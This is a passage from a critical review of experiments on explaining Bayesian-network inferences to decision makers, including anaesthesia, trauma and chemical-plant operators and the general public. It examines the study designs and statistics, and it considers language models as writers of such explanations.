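INSITE checks for this by keeping only the findings that seemed important and recomputing the result. The gap alone gives 0.020 instead of 0.50, so the selection must have left something out. A search then tests every combination of findings. Suermondt calls a set sufficient if it gives nearly the original result by itself, and explanatory if removing it changes the result substantially. A finding is crucial if it belongs to every set that is both sufficient and explanatory. Here those sets are the gap with the radar report, the gap with the aircraft report, and all three together, so the gap is crucial.

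Only the signal gap is crucial by this definition, so a list of crucial findings would mislead the officer in the same way as before. The screen also has to show the sufficient sets, perhaps as "the signal gap, plus either report of a meeting". INSITE listed both crucial findings and sufficient sets. The search takes much longer as findings are added, because nine findings already have 512 possible combinations. INSITE estimated the search time and, if it would be too long, removed findings one at a time and applied the check.

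To find the paths, INSITE looks for chains of arrows between the important findings and the hypothesis, and discards most chains in which some variable's probability hardly changed. It then removes arrows and recomputes the probabilities. Without the arrow from smuggling to the signal gap, the prior stays at 0.001 but the posterior falls from 0.50 to 0.048, so the arrow must have carried the evidence. Later methods for tracing evidence through intermediate variables build on these chains, including the one in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024).

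### The test in anaesthesia

Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, tested INSITE on ALARM, a research prototype that helps anaesthetists interpret monitor readings during surgery. ALARM is a Bayesian network with 37 variables, which *Performance Evaluation of the Machine Learning Algorithms Used in Inference Mechanism* lists as 8 diagnoses, 16 findings and 13 intermediate variables, with 46 arrows between them.

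The participants were six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students who had completed at least one clerkship in anaesthesia. Each assessed ten cases, which consisted of a short history and nine monitor values. They first worked without the computer, writing down the possible diagnoses, their reasons and what they would do next. Then they consulted ALARM, with INSITE's explanations for half the cases and without them for the other half, and answered the same questions again. Suermondt and Cooper matched the participants by experience and the cases by difficulty before assigning them at random. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged the answers.

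Thirteen people and ten cases make 130 assessments, 65 in each condition. The main changes after participants used the computer, along with their ratings of it, were these:

| Number of assessments in which | ALARM alone | ALARM with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the participant added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| the proportion of wrong diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 |
| the proportion of wrong diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 |
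| the planned actions became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| the planned actions became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| the participant rated ALARM's model too simple | 14 | 24 |
| the participant rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |

The explanations mostly kept people from adding new mistakes. They did little to remove existing ones, since the difference between 13 and 16 is too small to show an effect. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that ALARM's probabilities can seem counterintuitive, and that people who saw the reasons behind these probabilities were more willing to follow them.

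The confidence figures come from the anaesthetist's judgement of the planned actions. On a simpler scale, from continued monitoring to treatment, confidence rose in 24 assessments with explanations and 20 without, which is not a significant difference. Participants also did not find the advice more helpful with explanations.

The ratings of ALARM's model are more interesting, because the model was the same in both conditions. Participants may have noticed its limits only once they could see how it reasoned, which would suggest that explanations can encourage scepticism. But the evidence is weak. Suermondt and Cooper call the difference significant at p = 0.10, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Most researchers require one in twenty.

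The accuracy results passed that stricter test, with p-values of 0.01 and 0.03. These values are probably too low, because the calculation treats the 65 assessments in each condition as independent even though only 13 people made them. A student who misunderstands one monitor is likely to make the same mistake in several cases.

A more serious limitation is that Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, so as not to mislead anyone. Better performance therefore meant closer agreement with the computer, as they acknowledge, and an explanation that persuaded people to agree with anything would have done just as well. Greater confidence is dangerous when the diagnosis is wrong, but the experiment measured confidence only with correct advice. They list this problem first among their open questions.

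The reasons may not have produced the improvement. According to Šutovský's fuller account, the feature participants rated highest was INSITE's automatic identification of the diagnosis whose probability had changed most. They rated the effect of the evidence on intermediate variables among the lowest. Since ALARM was always right, the diagnosis that had changed most was probably often the correct one, and participants may have benefited simply from having it pointed out. A third condition that highlighted this diagnosis without any other explanation could have tested this.

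Suermondt and Cooper did not report how long participants took. They could explore each case on the computer for as long as they liked, which an anaesthetist with a deteriorating patient can't do. INSITE also needed extra computing time, and the paper leaves open whether clinicians would ask for explanations if they had to wait for them.

### The same design with some wrong advice

Two decades later, Šutovský knew of no other experiment on whether explaining a Bayesian network's inference improves decisions. He adapted the earlier design to detecting disease outbreaks from emergency patients' complaints. His program grouped patients by symptom and showed how much each group changed the odds of each disease. Twenty-two participants, nearly all students, assessed 16 simulated scenarios, and the system gave wrong advice in two of them.

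The explanations had no significant effect. After consulting the system, participants named the right disease in 73 per cent of scenarios without explanations, up from 63 per cent, and in 74 per cent with them, up from 69 per cent. When participants estimated the probability of an outbreak, their average error fell from 0.64 to 0.56 without explanations and from 0.63 to 0.54 with them. Answering 0.5 every time would have given an average error of 0.5, so participants did worse than that even with the system's help. Šutovský thinks they may have relied too heavily on the prior of 0.05 they were given, although 14 of the 16 scenarios contained an outbreak.

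This contradicts the anaesthesia result less than it might seem to. Šutovský replaced the disease names with letters to keep participants' existing knowledge from interfering, but that knowledge is the main thing an operator brings to an explanation. He observed that participants concentrated on finishing the task and had little reason to study how the system had reached its conclusions. He also calculated that detecting an effect as small as the one he measured on the probability estimates would take about 466 participants. His published results do not separate the two scenarios with wrong advice from the rest, and two would have been too few to show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

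## Trauma care: tracing evidence through the network, in diagrams and in words

A severe injury can impair the blood's ability to clot, a condition called coagulopathy, and a trauma team has only minutes to judge whether a patient is developing it. In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) worked with a Bayesian network that predicts coagulopathy within the first ten minutes of hospital care. They borrowed INSITE's idea of removing a finding to see how much it mattered, but wanted an explanation that would appear quickly and not require a doctor treating a bleeding patient to choose any settings. Their explanation has three levels of increasing detail, and the doctor can stop reading after any of them.

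### One patient's prediction

The network is a hybrid because it mixes categories, such as whether a long bone is broken, with continuous measurements, such as blood pressure. It also contains variables that nobody can observe in ten minutes, including perfusion (how well the blood delivers oxygen to the tissues) and the overall severity of the tissue injury.

For the patient in the published example, the network gave an 11 per cent probability of coagulopathy. The first level of the explanation sorts the findings into those that support the increase in risk and those that don't, strongest first:

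| Support the increase | Do not support it |
| --- | --- |
| At least 500 ml of fluids before hospital ("very important") | Systolic blood pressure of 168 |
| Coma score of 5 ("very important") | No long bone fracture |
| Blood in the chest ("very important") | Lactate of 0.9 |
| High-energy injury | |

(The coma score runs from 3 to 15, and 5 means deeply unconscious. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, so 0.9 is reassuring.)

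The program also described this patient's risk as a "14% increase" over the average trauma patient's. That is a relative increase, from about 9.7 per cent to 11 per cent, or little more than one percentage point. A doctor in a hurry could easily read it as 14 percentage points.

### Choosing which findings to show

To measure how far the probability moves when the program removes a finding, Kyrimi and colleagues use the Hellinger distance. For a yes-or-no hypothesis with probability p before the removal and q after it, this is

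D = √( ½ × [ (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))² ] )

The Hellinger distance always lies between 0 and 1, and it also works for continuous variables. INSITE's cross-entropy can fail when a probability is zero. The Hellinger distance also gives the same change in probability more weight near certainty, so going from 0.90 to 0.91 is a distance of 0.012, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 is a distance of 0.007.

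The program then needs a cut-off. INSITE required the user to specify how large a change in probability would be too small to matter, which is hard to judge in an emergency room. Kyrimi and colleagues automated the choice. Their cut-off is the distance from the posterior to a point halfway between the posterior and the prior. If fewer than half of the findings exceed the cut-off, the program moves the point closer to the posterior, step by step, until at least half do.

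They illustrate the rule with six unnamed findings, a prior of 0.097 and a posterior of 0.20. The halfway point is 0.1485, which gives a cut-off of 0.048. (The paper prints 0.48, which would exclude all six.)

| Finding | Probability without it | Distance | Effect on risk | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.089 | Raises | Yes |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.059 | Lowers | Yes |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.050 | Lowers | Yes |
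| 2 | 0.15 | 0.047 | Raises | No |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.009 | Raises | No |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.009 | Lowers | No |

The patient's risk has doubled, but the doctor would see one reason for the increase and two against it. Finding 2, which accounts for five percentage points, narrowly misses the cut-off. The program stops at three findings because that is half of the six.

The rule sets a minimum length for the list but no maximum. For the patient with the 11 per cent risk, the posterior and the prior are so close that any finding that shifts the risk by about 0.7 percentage points passes. The list is therefore likely to be long when strong findings cancel out. This is reasonable, because a doctor then needs to see the evidence on both sides.

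The label "very important" is more troublesome, because a doctor would naturally take it to mean clinically important. A finding gets the label if removing it alone changes the probability in the same direction as removing all the evidence would, but by more. The label therefore depends on how far the other findings cancel out. For the published patient, a finding that changes the probability by two percentage points would qualify. Finding 4 in the table above changes it by nine points and doesn't qualify, because all six findings together change it by ten.

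Speed has a cost too. Without INSITE's search through combinations, redundant findings can all disappear from the list.

### From the findings to the state of the patient

The second level shows which unobserved variables the evidence acts through. The program looks for them in the hypothesis's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once all of these are known, nothing else in the network can change the probability of the hypothesis. Coagulopathy's blanket has eleven variables. The program drops those already observed and those that aren't on a path from the evidence to the hypothesis, which leaves tissue injury and perfusion.

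For the published patient, the probability of severe tissue injury had risen from about 15 per cent to 49 per cent, and the probability of normal perfusion from about 75 per cent to 95 per cent. The patient was quite possibly badly injured, but oxygen was almost certainly still reaching the tissues, which the list of seven findings does not show by itself. This combination explains why the risk was barely above average despite three "very important" warnings, and a trauma doctor can recognise it at once. It also suggests watching blood pressure, because a drop would make normal perfusion less likely.

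The third level repeats the first for each of these two variables. The blood pressure, the lactate and the absence of fractures support normal perfusion, and the blood in the chest counts against it. Severe tissue injury has "partial" support from the coma score, the blood in the chest, the high-energy injury and, strangely, the absence of a long bone fracture.

The oddity probably comes from how the program assigns its labels. Injury severity has more than two possible values, and a finding can shift the probabilities of some in the same direction as the evidence as a whole and others in the opposite direction. The program compares the agreeing shifts with the opposing ones and labels the finding partial support if the agreeing shifts are larger. But it prints the result under a heading about severe injury alone, so a finding that makes severe injury *less* probable can still appear there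 as support.

### What the clinicians did with it

Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real cases, first unaided and then with the network's prediction. For half of the cases, they also saw the explanation. The design closely follows that of the anaesthesia experiment and has the same main weakness, which is that a group of clinicians had selected only cases that the network got right.

| Question | Result | p-value |
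| --- | --- | --- |
| Did assessments change after seeing the network's output? | Yes | 0.003 |
| Did the explanation increase trust in the prediction? | No detectable difference | 0.82 |
| Did it raise the assessed risk for patients with coagulopathy? | Yes | 0.048 |
| Did it lower the assessed risk for patients without it? | Not detectably | 0.98 |
| Did it make the prediction more useful for confirming an assessment? | Not detectably | 0.36 |
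| Did it make the prediction more useful for revising one? | Not detectably | 0.81 |

The clinicians' planned actions did not change at all. They rated 65 per cent of the explanations as clear.

The first result is weak evidence about explanations, because it includes the cases in which clinicians saw only the prediction. Only one result favours the explanation, with a p-value of 0.048. If the five comparisons between explanation and no explanation were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23 per cent of the time.

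Kyrimi and colleagues tested whether the explanation *lowered* the assessed risk for patients without coagulopathy. If the test was one-sided, as that wording suggests, a value so close to 1 (0.98) means that the assessed risk tended to go up for these patients as well. The explanation would then have made clinicians more worried about everyone, which looks like an improvement only in patients who have the condition. One clinician did comment that the weighting leaned towards coagulopathy.

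Kyrimi and colleagues also checked whether the explanation matched the clinicians' own reasoning. They counted a match if the explanation included at least half of the findings a clinician had named, with no penalty for extra ones, and 71 per cent of responses matched. But the program always lists at least half of the evidence. If a clinician named four findings and the program picked half of the evidence at random, it would include two or more of the four about 70 per cent of the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the explanations reflect how clinicians reason.

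The explanations might have changed so little because the clinicians were very experienced, the predictions mostly agreed with what they already thought, and a trauma team takes much the same first steps whatever the exact risk. The clinicians liked the first level and found the third too wordy. One asked for colour coding "in the heat of battle".

### Building a chain of reasoning

The trauma program lists findings and then the variables they act through, but it doesn't trace the whole route between them. Sevilla and colleagues use the route as the unit of explanation and call it a "factor argument". It is a path, or several joined paths, from one or more findings through the network's probability tables to the hypothesis.

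They demonstrate it on ASIA, an eight-variable teaching network about lung disease. Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, and the doctor wants to know about lung cancer. The network has an intermediate variable that is true if the patient has either tuberculosis or cancer. The calculation goes like this:

1. The X-ray is abnormal in 98 per cent of patients with either disease and 5 per cent of the others, so the result favours "tuberculosis or cancer" by about 20 to 1.
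2. The patient doesn't have tuberculosis, so "tuberculosis or cancer" is true exactly when the patient has lung cancer. The whole 20 to 1 passes on to lung cancer.
3. The strength of the argument is the logarithm of the final ratio, here about 3.0. If the hypothesis has more than two values, the method compares the one of interest with the average of the others.

At each table, the method multiplies the table by the incoming evidence and adds up the entries over the variables it doesn't need. It then divides the result by what the table would have given with no evidence, so that it passes only the change due to the evidence along the chain.

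The adding up has a weakness, because it gives every value of an unobserved variable equal weight. In the smuggling network, the table linking the signal gap to smuggling also includes the coverage hole. Only 2 per cent of traffic is in a hole, but the method would treat "in a hole" and "not in a hole" as equally likely. It would then calculate the probability of going silent as (0.59 + 1) / 2 = 0.795 for a smuggler and (0.01 + 1) / 2 = 0.505 for an honest vessel. The gap would appear to favour smuggling by 1.6 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, and the officer would read that one of the two main reasons for the alarm was weak.

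Sevilla and colleagues describe the formula as purely heuristic, and they compared it with a standard inference algorithm. For 200 random questions on networks of 5 to 37 variables, they multiplied each prior by the effects of the arguments. The average error was between 0.07 and 0.14 in probability, but the two methods ranked the answers very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.92. The arguments are therefore a decent guide to what matters, but they are a poor substitute for the probability the engine calculates. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, for example, an error of 0.1 can lower a probability from 0.25 to 0.15 and suppress the alarm.

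The method also becomes slow as the number of paths grows. Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks of around 20 variables, about half the size of the one used in the anaesthesia experiment.

### When two chains belong together

Two paths can be explained separately only if their effects multiply. Sevilla and colleagues test this by comparing the product of the separate effects with the effect of the combined argument.

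Their example is a variable C that is true exactly when A and B are both true. A and B each have a probability of one half, so C starts at odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is true, on its own, multiplies the odds by 3, and so does learning that B is true. Multiplying the two effects gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, but C is certain once both are known. The separate arguments leave out the interaction between A and B, so the program must combine them into one.

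Arguments are rarely exactly independent, so the program keeps two of them separate as long as the difference, measured in log-odds, stays under a set limit. The signal gap and the coverage hole clearly belong in one argument, because an officer who read about them in separate paragraphs might never connect them.

### Putting the chain into sentences

The program uses templates to turn each step into text, writing "is evidence that" for a step against an arrow and "causes" for a step along one. For the patient with the abnormal X-ray, it writes that the result is evidence that "tuberculosis or cancer" has become "strongly more likely", then does the same for lung cancer. A shorter version gives only the findings and the conclusion. A contrastive version first states what would usually follow from "tuberculosis or cancer", then how the absence of tuberculosis changes that.

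The strength words are coarse. "Weakly" starts at a change of 0.1 in log-odds, "moderately" at 0.5, "strongly" at 1 and "certainly" at 10. With natural logarithms, "strongly" covers changes in the odds from 2.7-fold to 22,000-fold. The signal gap, the meeting at sea and the two combined would all be labelled "strongly" if the program used their correct likelihood ratios of 20, 50 and 1,000.

To compare the sentences with the trauma program's lists, Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 of their professional contacts, all in computing or engineering, and excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed it. Participants saw ASIA examples explained in three ways. The baseline only stated how the probability had changed and showed the network before and after.

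| | Baseline | Trauma program's method | Factor arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to follow (out of 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped them understand (out of 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Factor arguments clearly did better than the trauma program's method, which did no better than giving no reasons at all. Some participants couldn't see why the method had disregarded certain evidence, and the idea of findings that "do not support" a change confused them.

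However, the engineers who rated the method had no patient to treat and no deadline, whereas it was designed for emergency doctors. A trauma doctor might well prefer a list of seven findings to several paragraphs, and even some of the engineers found the factor arguments too detailed. The ratings also measure only how well participants felt they understood, since they didn't have to answer questions about the network or make any decisions.

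### What the public understood

In 2025, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín used the same sentences in a larger study, *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*. They recruited 124 people online, most of whom knew little about Bayesian networks. A short lesson covered nodes, arrows and probability tables, and explained that evidence can travel from cause to effect or from effect to cause. It left out the concept of "explaining away" as too difficult.

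Half of the participants then answered all five quiz questions correctly, and another 29 per cent made one mistake. About 85 per cent understood that a finding can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows. Only 65 per cent could pick out an example of a node, and the most common mistake was to confuse a variable with its probability.

Participants next saw a prediction about a car accident. The car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the medical costs were around $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent. Most people found the bare prediction clear and fairly well justified, but still wanted to know how much each fact had contributed and how the network had weighed facts that pointed in opposite directions. Some questioned the starting probabilities, asking why "no damage" should be the most likely result of an accident. An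 operator could reasonably ask the same thing about a prior, and a chain that starts from the evidence doesn't explain where the prior came from.

After reading the explanation, most participants said that it helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust. These ratings come from the 88 people who remained after Babakov and colleagues excluded those who had failed the quiz or finished too quickly. Every participant saw the explanation, and the researchers asked about trust only afterwards. There was also no known outcome to check the network's prediction against, so nobody could tell whether the additional trust was deserved.

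The most useful complaint was about a mismatch between the text and the diagram. The text described one chain as "weakly" raising the probability of severe damage, while the diagram beside it showed the probability more than quadrupling. Both were correct, because the text covered a single path and the diagram showed the effect of all the evidence. But a reader has no way of knowing that and could reasonably conclude that one was wrong. Babakov and colleagues suggest updating the numbers in the diagram step by step, along with the text.

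### Testing understanding with questions

In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) did test whether people understood. They divided another 124 members of the public into four groups, which were given verbal explanations, coloured and animated diagrams, both, or neither. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about two small invented networks, one about a skin condition linked to a beach and a sunscreen.

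The explanations broke down each finding's effect by path. Knowing that someone had used the sunscreen raised the probability of the condition by 28 percentage points. It added 32 points because sunscreen users had probably been to the beach, and the sunscreen's direct effect subtracted 4. Where two findings interacted, the explanation showed what the first would have meant without the second. For example, an officer could learn that a signal gap would have been suspicious outside a coverage hole.

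All three kinds of explanation raised scores on questions about a finding's effect, its path through the network or its interaction with other findings, by between 0.21 and 0.51 marks per question out of a possible 1. On questions about single findings, the group given both words and diagrams scored higher than the group given diagrams alone.

But participants could find the answers to all these questions in the explanations. The explanations made no detectable difference on questions that required further reasoning, such as working out what effect an additional finding would have. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to the limited training. The lack of a difference on these questions matters a great deal for operators, because an officer who has information the engine lacks must do this kind of reasoning.

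### Building a network instead of reading one

People can do more with a Bayesian network when they build it themselves. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) gave 59 members of the public three difficult problems involving unreliable sources, conflicting evidence and explaining away. One group used BARD, a program that guides beginners through choosing variables, connecting them, filling in the probabilities and querying the result. The other group received general training in probability and a blank document.

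The BARD group earned 48 per cent of the available marks, compared with 32 per cent for the others. On the questions stated explicitly in the problems, the scores were 48 and 20 per cent. The BARD group also had 3.5 hours of training instead of 1.5, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the software.

The experiment's participants were in almost the opposite situation to an operator. They had two and a half hours per problem, and they knew every assumption in the network because they had built it. An operator gets a conclusion from a network that someone else built and has to discover its assumptions from the explanation. The experiment therefore supports letting analysts build their own models, and perhaps letting experienced officers help build the engine's models. It provides little evidence about whether an officer on shift would understand an alarm better.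 A middle course would be to let operators change a finding and see how the probability changes, which several participants in the car-accident study asked for.

### Language models as writers

Template sentences are clumsy and differ from the way people explain things. *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks* collected human experts' explanations of inferences in a Bayesian network, and the results exposed limitations in the existing algorithms. A language model could write more naturally. Nyberg and colleagues consider using one the obvious next step, but warn that someone must validate the text so that it doesn't misrepresent the inference.

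The language model should probably not do the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' probability estimates with exact Bayesian answers as evidence accumulated. With reasoning modes off, the models drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. Reasoning reduced the error considerably, and one model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten pieces of evidence. But the engine already computes the posterior, so a second, less reliable calculation adds nothing.

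A developer can't assume that a model's explanation is sound because its diagnosis is correct. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures the faithfulness of explanations by comparing how much each concept in a question affected the model's answer with how much the model's explanation implied that it did. On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 received a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50. In one example, a model's answer depended heavily on the patient's mental state on arrival, which its explanations seldom mentioned. These models are old now, but *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, still found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

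In those studies, the language model explained its own answer. When a model instead puts a Bayesian network's reasoning into words, its explanation is easier to check, because the engine can compute the true effect of every finding. Suppose the model writes that a vessel in a coverage hole is suspicious "mainly because it went silent". The engine removes the signal gap and recalculates the probability. It stays at 0.048, so the program rejects the sentence before an officer sees it. The hard part is extracting claims from free text reliably enough to test them.

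In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) use one software agent to write an account of a model's output and others to critique its faithfulness and coherence, after which the writer revises it. They developed this method to explain AI models in general rather than Bayesian networks. If the critics are also language models, they may share the writer's mistakes, so for a Bayesian network it would be safer to have the engine check the numbers and the critics judge only the style.

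Language models can also help to build the network. *Novel Methods for Bayesian Networks Construction and Explanation using Natural Language* summarises doctoral research that includes a case study of this approach. The case study also generated explanations from the network and collected feedback from real users. Checking an explanation against the engine would not catch a mistake made while building the network. If the language model added an arrow that shouldn't exist, a faithful explanation would repeat the error, and only a reader who knew the domain could notice it.

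## The chemical plant control room: recommendations during alarm floods

One fault in a chemical plant can trip many alarms, because each piece of equipment feeds the next. If the cooling water to a heat exchanger fails, a low-flow alarm sounds on the water line. The product then leaves the exchanger too hot and sets off temperature alarms downstream, and pressure alarms may follow. Engineers call this an alarm flood. All of these alarms may be accurate, but most are set off by consequences of the fault, and the operator has to find the cause while more keep arriving. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, where there is no emergency, from nuisance alarms, which ignore the context, and names tightly coupled equipment as a common cause of nuisance alarms.

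A probabilistic engine ought to help here, since it can test whether a single hypothesis accounts for all the alarms at once.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built such an engine for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant by design. (Two of the paper's authors worked for Hugin Expert, whose software runs the engine.) Participants had to deal with three faults:

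| Fault | What goes wrong | What the operator has to do | Alarm flood? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control | The automatic control of nitrogen flow into the methanol tank fails | Set the flow by hand | No |
| Nitrogen supply | The tank's main nitrogen source fails | Switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump power meanwhile | No |
| Cooling | The cooling water control fails and nobody can fix it from the control room | Call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating during the repair | Yes |

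The tank needs nitrogen because a pump keeps drawing methanol out of it. If nothing fills the space, the pressure falls and the tank can collapse.

### How the engine finds a fault and ranks the actions

The engine is a dynamic influence diagram, a Bayesian network with a copy of its variables for each time step. It also has nodes for the operator's possible actions and for how bad each outcome would be. The plant's version covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.

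The time steps matter because a dangerous trend can look harmless at first. The pressure in the tank depends on the mass of gas divided by its volume. Suppose the nitrogen flow stops when the pressure is 101,900 pascals, and pumping enlarges the gas space by 0.6 per cent of its starting volume each minute. After one minute the pressure is about 101,300 pascals, still within the range the model treats as safe (101,200 to 102,600), so an engine that predicted only one minute ahead would recommend nothing. By the ninth minute the pressure is below 96,800 pascals, where the model treats an accident as certain.

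To detect a fault, the engine checks whether the readings fit together. For readings e₁ to eₙ, it calculates

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

A positive conflict value means the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the automatic control is on 95 per cent of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 3.5 per cent of the time, mostly because someone has set it low by hand. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 3.3 per cent of the time, but they do so only 1 per cent of the time. The conflict is log(3.3/1), or about 1.2.

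The engine then looks for a fault that would resolve the conflict. A control failure has a prior probability of 0.01 here, and the joint probability of the failure, the automatic setting and the low flow is 0.0095. Adding the failure to the readings lowers the conflict to about −3.4, so the engine adopts the failure as the diagnosis. Its posterior probability is 0.0095 / 0.01, or 0.95.

Next, the engine compares the possible actions by expected utility, which is the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

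EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e, a)

Here a is an action, h an outcome, e the evidence and U the value of the outcome, which is negative for a loss. The published formula leaves the action out of the probability, even though changing the nitrogen flow is meant to make an accident less likely and the model includes that effect.

Suppose that, given the evidence, the probability of a control failure is 0.7 and that of a supply failure is 0.3. Suppose also that losing the tank would cost $1 million, the paper's rough figure for a tank explosion. The accident probabilities below are invented.

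| Action | Accident if the control has failed | Accident if the supply has failed | Overall | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the flow by hand | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.127 | −$127,000 |
| Switch to the backup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | −$50,000 |

Switching to the backup is better, although setting the flow by hand is the right remedy for the more probable fault. An operator who saw only "probable control failure: switch to backup" might reasonably think the system had made a mistake. To understand the advice, the operator would also need to see the 30 per cent chance of a supply failure and how badly setting the flow by hand would turn out in that case.

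The plant's engine avoids this puzzle by settling on one fault before it compares the actions. If it treats the control failure as certain, setting the flow by hand has the highest expected utility, −$10,000. Settling on one fault makes the advice easier to explain, because the action always matches the displayed cause, but it ignores the uncertainty in the diagnosis. When the nitrogen supply fails, for example, the engine first diagnoses a control valve failure and corrects this only after a recalculation ten seconds later. That delay does little harm in a tank that takes minutes to lose pressure, but a slower correction could be expensive.

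The diagram divides quantities into intervals, so it can recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour but not an exact figure. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, picks an exact figure, such as 5.6. If that figure falls outside the interval, the operator sees the interval instead. This check is a sensible safeguard against a bad number, but it can't show why 5.6 is better than 4.5.

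### What the operator saw

The support screen had four parts: a list of alarms, the ordinary procedures, a graph of important plant values, and a box for the system's suggestions. The suggestion gave the identified fault and a shortened procedure with the values to set, according to *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023). It left out the ordinary procedures' steps for troubleshooting and checking the result. The operator also learned the fault's possible consequences.

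The operator did get a partial reason, since "control valve failure" explains why someone should switch the nitrogen to manual. But the published descriptions of the display mention no probability for the fault, no readings behind the diagnosis and no comparison with other actions. In the US Army's terms, the display was fairly complete on the proposed action and gave some information about outcomes, but very little about the rationale.

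This was partly deliberate, because Mietkiewicz and colleagues wanted to avoid overwhelming people. They suggest adding a "what if" display showing the consequences of following the advice. A much smaller addition might have been enough for the two tank faults. The nitrogen flow is normally 3.9 to 4 cubic metres per hour when the automatic control is working, so the line "automatic control is on, but the flow is far below 3.9" would have given operators most of the engine's evidence. They could confirm it with one look at the tank display.

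### Faster with single faults, no better in the flood

The full experiment had 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23 that received increasing support. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had the recommendations as well. Each person had about an hour of training and then faced all three faults.

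The best test of the recommendations compares the last two groups, because both had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give these average times for 21 people in each group, in seconds:

| Fault | Reaction without | Reaction with | Response without | Response with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
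| Cooling | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

"Reaction" is the time until the operator switched to manual control. For the two tank faults, "response" is the time until the operator made the correct adjustment or switched to the backup. Recommendations clearly shortened the reaction to both tank faults and the response to the supply failure. The other differences were not significant.

The last row is easy to misread. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines the response time for the cooling fault as a survival time, meaning how long the operator kept the temperature under control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so longer is better. If the same definition applies to the figures above, people with recommendations kept control for 108 seconds less on average. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.08), but it is certainly not evidence of an improvement.

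Amazu and colleagues compared all four groups, using data from 87 of the participants. For both tank faults, people with recommendations set off fewer alarms and recovered faster. They also had better outcomes when the nitrogen supply failed (p = 0.004). During the alarm flood, they acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018), but no other difference was significant. If the roughly ten measures for that scenario were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in six.

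Sorting the alarms by priority did seem to help in the flood. People with sorted alarms were less likely than those with unsorted alarms to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034), and they kept control for longer (p = 0.002), but they set the cooling temperature less accurately. A fixed priority ranking requires no probabilistic engine or explanation.

A probabilistic engine could still help in a flood. Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a model of the whole process infeasible, so they built a smaller one for the cooling fault. The system's first suggestion, to adjust the cooling water by hand, didn't work, and the next was to call the supervisor. After that, the system could only propose reactor temperatures while somebody else made the repair. The flood was the hardest of the three tests for the operator and the one where the engine could help least.

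People also struggled to follow good advice once alarms accumulated. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did.

### Workload and awareness of the situation

People with recommendations reported less frustration on the questionnaire than people without them, but their scores for overall workload, mental demand, time pressure and effort were about the same. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the system reduced workload, which is a broader claim than these results support.

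A later analysis of 41 participants, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), gives somewhat better support. People with recommendations had smaller pupils during critical alarms, about 3.3 millimetres compared with 3.5 to 3.6. Pupils widen with mental effort, so this may mean that the task was easier. But pupils also respond to light, and the groups may have looked at parts of the screen that differed in brightness. The p-value of 0.003 is probably too low, because the calculation treats repeated measurements of the same person as independent. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

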